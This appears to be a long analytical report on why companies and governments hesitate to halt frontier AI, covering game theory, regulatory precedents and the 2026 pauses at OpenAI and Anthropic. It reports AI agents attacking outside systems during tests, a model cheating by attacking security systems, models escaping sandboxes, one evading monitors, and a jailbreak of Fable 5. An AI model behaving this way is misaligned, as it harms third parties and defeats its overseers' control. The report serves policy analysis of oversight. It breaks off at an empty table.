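The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled diffusion of responsibility as a game. In Diekmann (1985), *Volunteer's Dilemma*, any of N parties can carry out a rescue, but loses c by doing so. If at least one does, every party gains b, which is more than c. If nobody does, none of them gains b. The parties choose at the same time, without knowing what the others will do.

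In the prisoner's dilemma, carrying on was the better choice for each company whatever its rival did, but here the best choice depends on what the others do. A party should stop the system if nobody else will, and otherwise it should avoid the burden of acting.

Suppose the parties are identical and reason in the same way. Each then acts with a probability that makes acting and holding back equally attractive. Let q be the chance that any one party holds back. A party that acts gets b − c for certain. A party that holds back gets b unless all the N − 1 others hold back too, which is worth b × (1 − q^(N−1)) on average. Setting the two equal gives

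q^(N−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The chance that all N hold back is q^N, which is

(c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If acting costs a fifth of what the rescue is worth to each party, the results are:

| Parties able to act | Chance that a given party acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

Adding a party makes the others hold back more often, enough that the group as a whole becomes less likely to act. As parties are added, the chance that nobody acts rises toward 20%, the ratio of cost to benefit, but never exceeds it. A higher cost of acting therefore raises this chance more than additional parties do. If the cost were half the benefit, the chance that none of five parties would act would be 42%.

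In this game, several parties may each carry out a rescue that needed only one of them. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, showed that removing this waste doesn't solve the problem, because larger groups still fail more often when only one of the volunteers has to act.

The model helps explain why each party is tempted to wait, but it is poor at predicting how often a real group will fail to act. Students in the seizure experiment held back more when they believed others were listening, but the calculated chance that nobody would help by the end stayed at about 15% for one, two or five listeners. On the street, people got more help when more bystanders were present. *Let George Do It* also points out that many large groups have overcome this kind of free-riding.

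The game also has solutions in which one known party always acts and the others safely leave the job to it. There is one such solution for each of the N parties, but Diekmann (1993) notes that groups usually can't reach one without coordination. Companies that share control of an AI system could coordinate by naming the responsible party in a contract, which strangers in a station can't do.

### Where companies differ from the players

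Companies can also telephone each other, which changes the decision each one faces. According to Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, when parties can observe one another, each has to decide how long to wait in the hope that someone else goes first, while the delay makes everyone worse off. A call might settle the matter in minutes, or it might prolong the delay by leading to a series of meetings about what each company intends to do.

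The game assumes that one volunteer is enough, but sometimes a lasting halt needs permissions held by different parties, who must all act. Perez argues that the developer, the business using an AI agent and the operator of its infrastructure can each stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it. Suppose each of three parties is 80% likely to act, independently of the others. The halt fails less than 1% of the time if one party is enough, but 49% of the time if all three must act.

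Each player must also gain more from a rescue than it loses by carrying it out. This may not hold for a business customer that would lose sales during a halt and suffer little from an accident that harms strangers. Such a customer would leave the system running even if nobody else could stop it. Its presence does harm if a regulator or developer relies on it as an extra safeguard.

Finally, companies face very different costs, and the formula then gives strange results. With two unequal parties, each holds back with a probability equal to the other's ratio of cost to benefit. If the ratio is 0.1 for a developer and 0.5 for its cloud host, the developer holds back half the time and the host only a tenth of the time, even though a halt costs the host much more relative to what it would gain. Real companies would more plausibly expect the developer to act, which works well as long as the developer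 sees the danger and is willing to stop the system.

### Who sees the danger, who can act and who pays

Five kinds of organisation may have some part in stopping a frontier model, and they usually differ in what they know as well as in what they would lose:

| Party | What it is likely to see | What it can stop | What stopping would cost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test results, activity logs and user complaints | Training, internal use, release and the copies it controls | Sales and time |
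| Cloud host | Computing use, network traffic and bills | The chips it supplies | Rent from a major customer |
| Testing contractor | The model's behaviour in its own tests | Those tests | Its fee and perhaps the next contract |
| Business customer | Faults in its own product | That product | Lost service to its own customers |
| Regulator | Mostly what companies and victims report | Whatever the law lets it order | A legal challenge and political criticism |

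The developer can see the most and intervene most widely, so the others have a reasonable excuse for waiting. A contractor that notices something odd may stay quiet on the grounds that the developer has more data. The developer may take that silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, so a warning can be missed even if neither is careless.

People outside these organisations may see the danger first but have no power to stop the system. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while a child is alone in the kitchen. The child can see the smoke but has no account on the system, and the oven has no button the child can press.

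### The cloud host's interests

A company that hosts an AI model could stop every copy running on its chips by cutting them off, whether or not the developer agreed. Hosts would be a good safeguard if they were independent of developers, but the largest ones rarely are. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power, own shares in it, and sell access to its models through their cloud services. Google also trains competing models. Microsoft had similar roles at OpenAI in 2023, when it offered to hire the staff who opposed the board.

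A host has a financial reason to wait for the developer to stop the system. Anthropic must pay for most of the computing power it has reserved even if it doesn't use it, so its hosts still get paid if Anthropic orders a halt. A host that cut off the chips itself would probably lose that income, and it could face a claim for breach of contract if the danger turned out not to be real.

A host that owns shares in the developer has a stronger reason than an ordinary supplier to avoid a halt, but also a stronger reason to prevent a disaster. Suppose a host holds 10% of a developer worth $1.5 trillion. If a halt lowers the developer's value by 1%, the host loses $1.5 billion on its shares, but it would lose far more if a disaster ruined the developer. Which reason is stronger depends on how likely the host thinks a disaster is, and it may know little about that because customers expect a cloud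 company not to look through their data.

A host that competes with the developer also risks looking self-interested. If Google cut off Anthropic's access to chips over a safety concern, many people would suspect it of trying to weaken a rival, even if the concern was sound. Google might therefore prefer to pass its evidence to Anthropic or a regulator, which would leave the decision to someone else.

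### Responsibility in the incidents of 2026

In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, Hugging Face could see the intrusion but not its source, and it stopped the intrusion four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Diffusion of responsibility explains little about that delay, and a stronger duty on bystanders to intervene would not have helped. As the victim, Hugging Face had every reason to act, and it did so without waiting for another company to step in. But it could not ask OpenAI to turn off the agents because it didn't know they were OpenAI's. A faster way to trace an agent to its operator would have helped.

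Anthropic's tests raise the separate question of who should have been watching. In a filing before the share sale, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached outside computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed this to a testing partner, which it said had left internet access on although the instructions required it to be off. Anthropic later suspended some of the tests.

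Anthropic gave this account to investors when blame mattered to its share price. Even if it is entirely accurate, it shows only who made the original mistake. The models belonged to Anthropic, and the sessions ran long enough for either company to check whether the instructions had worked. Each company may have assumed the other was watching, with Anthropic expecting its partner to monitor the connection and the partner expecting Anthropic to monitor the models. The disclosure doesn't establish who was responsible for stopping a session that went wrong, which the companies could have settled by contract before the first test.

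OpenAI reported the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics 12 weeks after it happened and between 10 and 40 days after learning of it. Until then, the government agency could not check for damage or look for other intrusions, because the only company that knew about the breach had not told it.

OpenAI finally reported the breach by emailing a publicly listed address. The sender of such an email can feel that the government is now handling the matter, even though no particular official has to read it or reply. A phone call to a named security officer would have made one person responsible. That officer would have been in a similar position to the students who believed they were alone with the sick man and knew that nobody else would go for help.

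## What deters a government from halting a leading AI company?

An official who receives a clear warning about an AI system may still hesitate to order a halt. The government wouldn't lose sales, but critics could accuse the official of helping China, hurting the economy, exceeding the law or misunderstanding the technology. The US government nonetheless forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. The order didn't slow the training of new models, and Anthropic had already fallen out with the administration.

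### What an official stands to lose

In late September 2026, days after agreeing with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". According to Arab News, his reason was that the country was leading China by a lot and should stay ahead. An official who ordered a broad halt after that would be defying the president. If a Chinese company later caught up, the official would probably be blamed, even if the halt had made no difference.

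A halt could also damage an economy that depends heavily on AI spending. Jason Furman, a former White House economist, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. He added that other sectors would have grown faster without the boom, so the figure overstates what the country would lose. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein believes that in June 2026 the government wanted a quick settlement with Anthropic because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

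In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required a shutdown capability. He began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned that the bill could hold back innovation. He also objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That criticism is reasonable, so the message doesn't prove that he was mainly protecting the industry.

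Companies had lobbied hard against the bill before the veto. OpenAI and several venture capital firms opposed it, as did some California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Since then the industry has put more money into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Other officials could see that regulating AI companies might hurt their careers.

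Governments are also customers of these companies. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to the Commerce Department on June 18 that public agencies and businesses relied on frontier models, including for finding and repairing security flaws (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Commerce seems to have accepted part of this argument. When it began to relax its order, it first gave selected American organisations access to Mythos 5, the version cyber-defenders used, which had fewer safeguards.

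The law is another deterrent. Ten days before the June order, Trump signed Executive Order 14,409, which asks developers to voluntarily show their most advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release. Section 3(c) bars reading Section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing or approval of new models, and Perez points out that the executive order gave Commerce no legal basis for its action against Anthropic. An official who uses a power from another field, as Commerce did, can expect a legal challenge.

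Officials also usually know less about a model than its developer does. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), people involved in the June dispute said that the technology was moving fast and the government was struggling to keep up. The Commerce Department has its own evaluators at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the warning that set off the June order came from Amazon.

### How Commerce took two models offline

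Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials, who sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Fortune (2026), Bessent was already leading the response to Mythos because attacks using it could threaten the global financial system. Amazon, Anthropic's cloud host and part-owner, thus left the decision to the government.

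The next three weeks can be pieced together from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's own announcements:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released both models |
| June 11 | Jassy called Bessent |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, by its account |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Commerce's letter reached Anthropic |
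| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lost access to Fable 5 |
| June 26 | Commerce let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce withdrew the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returned worldwide |

The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that it refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release a few days earlier.

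The government never published the order. Reuters saw a copy of the letter and reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience. Anthropic said it received no specific details of the danger, only a spoken description of the jailbreak.

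Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, which let outsiders check its legal basis. Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found two weaknesses in the authority Lutnick cited. The regulation concerns military intelligence users in a defined group of countries, but he applied it to foreign nationals from all countries. It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it, because the user receives only answers and never the weights or source code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

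Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers and training their own model on them, as Anthropic has complained. The essay responds that existing rules don't treat the possibility of laborious copying as an export. Rozenshtein found the order's legal framework plausible on its face but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered remote access. A customer of Anthropic sued on June 23, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, before the courts had much time to settle the question.

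Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the evidence. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later tested several other public models to support its claim that they could do the same. Less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit. Sacks, by contrast, described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable.

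Anthropic had the most to gain from its own tests, but it named the models, so rivals and officials could check the results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also supported its position in an open letter to Lutnick. On the public evidence, the halt looks needless, or at least far broader than the flaw required. Still, the government had one good reason for caution. Fable had the full abilities of Mythos behind its safeguards, and officials who had just seen one way past those safeguards couldn't be sure how much more another might expose.

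### The terms of return

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought well of the old safeguards, which its order had treated as inadequate.

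Lutnick's letter of June 30 lists three commitments by Anthropic, as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

Anthropic separately promised early access for government testers and computing power for their research. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick set no criteria for doing so, and he gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Customers, who had lost access to the models for 18 days, got no protection.

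Perez is more favourable about how Commerce restored access. It did so in stages, after Anthropic supplied evidence of a repair, and he notes that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover how to restart it. The staged return is worth copying, though with a published rule, an official could have told Anthropic on the first day what evidence would be enough.

The episode also changed what other developers can expect. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the executive order's voluntary process, according to S&P Global (2026). Companies may therefore feel obliged to join a process that the president described as optional.

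### Does a security motive make a halt easier?

In June 2026, fear of China was a reason to act. Lutnick's order restricted who could use two finished models. American companies could keep training, and Anthropic kept selling its older models, so Commerce could present the halt as protecting the country's lead. Trump's remark in September was about the speed of American development, which a halt in training would reduce.

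Using export law also lowered the legal and bureaucratic hurdles. Kessler told the committee that an "is informed" letter did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Lutnick could act within a day, in private, without showing his evidence to anyone outside the government. The four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had skipped the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for newly controlled technology. Kessler's answer addressed interagency review better than it addressed public notice.

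The threat of blame probably pushed officials the same way, since caution was safer for them, as it is for drug regulators. Jassy's call to Bessent had given them a specific warning from a credible company. If Chinese intelligence had then used Fable in an attack, investigators would have known who had received the warning and done nothing.

None of this would help much with a model that escaped control and endangered its developer's own country. An export order can deny foreigners access to a model, but it can't easily stop an internal test run by American staff. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the federal government responded mainly with inquiries and proposed legislation. National security concerns make it easier to restrict access to a finished model, but they could make it harder to halt training, because officials who see AI as a strategic asset will want more of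 it.

### Did politics decide which company to stop?

Anthropic was an easier target than most of its rivals. It had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused it of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a company's products from its work. The Pentagon objected that Anthropic restricted its model too much, the opposite of Commerce's objection in the June order.

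Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it and had no good reason to believe the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under another law. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to prevent uses the Pentagon considered authorised. The judges wrote that the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought that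 openly enforcing a restriction was not the kind of risk Congress had meant.

The two rulings can both stand, because the appeals court said it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions. Neither concerns the Commerce Department, so they don't establish why Lutnick acted. But one court concluded that another part of the same government had recently punished Anthropic for its opinions.

The June order also appears to have been selective. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's models, yet only Anthropic received an order. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and that Hegseth publicly celebrated the shutdown. Explaining the decision, one official told Axios that everybody had called Anthropic a bad actor and that those who had given it another chance now felt betrayed.

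There is also evidence against this view. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated. The White House had been repairing relations with Anthropic before June, and Lutnick and Bessent later helped calm the dispute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The government also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 in June, though that request was much gentler than an order that took a model away from its users.

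Most plausibly, Amazon's report gave officials a real reason for concern, and their distrust of Anthropic led them to choose a harsher response. An official who halted a company with allies in the White House would take a much greater political risk. Selective halts are also harmful when the danger is real, because the company can dismiss the order as revenge and many people will believe the company.

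Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its public positions on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing and unfavourable visa decisions for staff, according to Newsbeast, a Greek news site citing Politico. A developer that expects such treatment has a reason to say less about the dangers it finds, and officials depend on developers for much of what they know.

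### A reactor and an airliner

Better laws and more expertise would remove two of the deterrents, but two older cases show that regulators can have both and still hesitate to order a shutdown. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor in the US, keeps inspectors at the plants and can order any reactor to close.

In August 2001, after inspectors found dangerous cracks at another plant, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the owners of similar reactors to look for cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor lid. It wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by December 31. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, wanted to wait until a refuelling stop planned for the end of March 2002, because an inspection meant shutting the plant down. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by the deadline, but they never issued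 it and agreed to let the reactor run until February 16.

In March workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure cooling water. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant and its emergency systems would have had to prevent a meltdown. The plant stayed closed for two years.

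The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had let the Davis-Besse plant keep running largely to reduce the financial impact on its owner, FirstEnergy. He also found that the agency had informally come to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, although its rules allowed it to act whenever it lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. Engineers who opposed the Challenger launch were likewise expected to prove that it was unsafe. The commission's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the inspector general's criticism and said that the staff had put safety first. The staff were worried about cracks and did not know about the hole in the reactor's lid, but an inspection in December 2001 would very likely have found it.

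FirstEnergy stood to lose much less from a shutdown than a frontier AI developer would, and the NRC faced few of the pressures that an AI regulator would face. Nobody thought that closing one reactor in Ohio would help China or frighten the stock market. If officials with clear authority still gave so much weight to one company's finances, a new statute alone is unlikely to make regulators halt a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

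The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had equally clear authority over the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix it. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019.

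China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 11, 2019, the day after the model's second fatal crash. The European Union and many other countries followed on March 12. Boeing's chief executive called Trump that day to vouch for the plane, and that evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review had found no basis for grounding it. Canada grounded it on the morning of March 13, and the United States did so a few hours later. Elwell explained that new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage had linked the two crashes.

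The FAA says it waits for data, and the new evidence strengthened the case for a grounding. But some of its engineers had already recommended one, according to a later investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general. One engineer had estimated a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, though the analysis was unfinished and managers had not reviewed it. The two crashes had killed an average of 173 people, so the estimate implied about 43 expected deaths in two months. Even a rough estimate that high should have been enough to ground the aircraft temporarily.

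By March 13, 2019, the FAA was almost the only major regulator that had not grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, which changed the risk to its officials. Two days earlier, they could have been blamed for overreacting if they had grounded the plane. Now, if a third crash had happened in America, it would have looked like their fault for ignoring the other regulators' warning.

### Could Europe go first?

The European Commission is the most obvious candidate for that role in AI. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with measures up to a recall. As of early October, there were no widely reported cases of it using that power against a model.

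The European Commission has gone only two months without using its power to restrict models, which is too short a time to call it reluctant. It would normally request documents or test the model first, and it can open a formal dialogue in which the developer offers binding commitments in place of a restriction. Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the rules.

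European officials have their own reasons to hesitate. Many European businesses and public bodies use American models and would lose them in a recall. In August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. A Commission order against OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore start a trade dispute that affects industries unrelated to AI.

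A European order would also apply only in the European market, so the developer could go on training and selling elsewhere. China's aviation regulator had no power over American airlines when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, but the FAA grounded the plane two days later. However, the two crashes that had already happened were visible to everyone.

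## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic did stop work?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own work several times without waiting for a regulator to act. By that spring, a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board had already delayed the release of models. These halts show that AI companies will sometimes stop work. They are weaker evidence that a company would withdraw a profitable model, because nearly all of them affected training or models the public could not yet use.

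### The committee that can hold back a release

OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025 kept the Safety and Security Committee under the nonprofit's board. The committee can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Its members therefore don't have to prove that a model has crossed a threshold in OpenAI's safety framework before they stop its release, whereas the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch were expected to prove that it was unsafe.

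The committee's chair, the AI researcher Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the operating company's. He can attend all meetings of the operating company's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as its directors. He therefore has a better chance of hearing about a problem in time than the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, who relied on Altman for much of what they knew.

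Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter as testifying at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models many other times by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

The committee's postponement of a product is the best evidence that people at OpenAI will accept a halt from the board. Apparently nobody rebelled against it, whereas nearly all the staff rebelled when the directors dismissed a popular chief executive. Informal delays may matter as much as formal ones, since people can slow a release by asking about missing data, without accusing a colleague of recklessness.

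Still, OpenAI hasn't published which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. It is also unclear whether the two formal requests came before or after the 2025 agreement. Most companies would accept a request to wait a few days for more test results, so the lack of resistance may only mean the committee asked for little.

The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have staff of their own. Their clearest power is over releases, but the attack on Hugging Face began in a test of an unreleased model. The agreement also lets them oversee safety during development, but outsiders don't know whether they could order a test or training run to stop.

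### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's first pause of the summer was too short. On July 4, agents in its tests crashed an internal server. The company patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, before staff understood what the agents were doing. Agents attacked Hugging Face within the week.

OpenAI stopped much more work once it knew that its own agents were responsible. It paused the frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for succeeding. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, according to its *Pacing model development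 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

On August 7, OpenAI found a second reason to slow down. After testing its next model, Astra, it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities", the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also told the US government that it planned to delay the release.

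The framework thus gave OpenAI a reason to halt that it had agreed to in advance, but was much less help in deciding when to restart. OpenAI had intended to add safeguards for critical-level models before any model reached that level, but *Not For Private Gain* points out that it had not done so when Astra arrived. The company therefore decided how much protection was enough while its work was on hold and the delay was becoming more expensive.

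According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on August 28 after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1. It released the first version of Astra on September 3. It could do so without the large run, which was for later versions.

OpenAI kept selling its existing models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. After the breach, it designed a test that gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. With its commercial safeguards off, Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests that imitated the original evaluation, while Astra never tried. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, it had a good reason to keep selling Sol, but the evidence comes from its own tests.

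OpenAI also set a rule in advance for halting later training and tests. Automated detectors look for signs of trouble inside the model as it works and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

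This rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue. According to OpenAI, people still have to carry out the pause, though Fortune (2026) described it as automatic. Those people could hesitate. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

### The September pause and the shelved model

OpenAI's new controls failed within weeks. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until October 1. This pause was shorter than the August one but restricted internal use more.

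During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up some of its services. They used these flaws and mistakes to escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI added that none of the agents found an easy way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

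The September halt was clearly needed, since it exposed real weaknesses. At least some of them had probably existed when OpenAI restarted its largest run in August, so that restart looks premature. A company under pressure to resume can fix the faults it knows about and still have little idea how many remain.

On September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of its Astra model. Its own researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This halt probably affected sales more directly than the training pauses did, because the model was close to reaching customers. But OpenAI could still sell the earlier Astra, which it had released that month.

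### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic had delayed a release over safety well before 2026. In February 2025 its safety staff warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own models, and Amodei was completing an investment deal that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

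The danger turned out not to be real, so the halt was unnecessary, but it was still a sensible decision because checking meant only a week's delay. Amodei called it "painful" because of the competition, which suggests that even a short delay can feel like a sacrifice to the person who orders it.

Anthropic then held back a much more capable model, Mythos, from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote on X that the delay had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. If he is right, this was the largest loss from a release delay that either company has described. But he was estimating his own company's loss months afterwards, and outsiders can't easily check how far ahead Anthropic was.

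In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into outside systems during tests. It then halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which it wrote at the end of August. Fortune reports that Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system to stop a model that tries to escape a test. Anthropic had already begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April.

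Anthropic's next delay appears in two documents. In its prospectus of October 26, the company told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for a new model by more than a month. On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches argues that these are the same delay, which is very likely because Anthropic gave the same main reason both times, to protect the model's weights from theft.

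In November Amodei gave a second reason for the delay, the need to improve alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress by January was too slow. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept selling its current products and moved more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security projects. Smaller research projects also continued.

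Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic had postponed the full internal use of one frontier model, paused the general release of new ones, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Tech Trenches says the release pause covers some newer models until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so it had new products to sell during the pause.

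### Fourteen days or sixty?

In the same announcement, Amodei introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its staff will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. They may still use it for safety and security research once they have confirmed it is safe to use internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before using it to help build the next one.

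Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend the period. Global News attributes the gap between this proposal and Anthropic's own 14-day rule to pressure from investors. Competition explains the gap at least as well, since a law would slow Anthropic's rivals too. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says the company may lengthen it.

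The shorter wait could still have some effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate how much each measure would delay the arrival of AI that fully automates AI research and of AI that can do nearly all office work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to AI that does nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
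| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are middle estimates from very wide ranges, and they assume developers follow the rule throughout a period of rapid progress. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small in his model because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the company can use what it learns when the run starts.

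### The halts of 2026 compared

OpenAI and Anthropic presented these halts as company decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether executives, a committee or the board made them. The first column therefore lists only the company.

| Who decided | What stopped | Trigger | What kept running | Duration | Condition for restarting | Visible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
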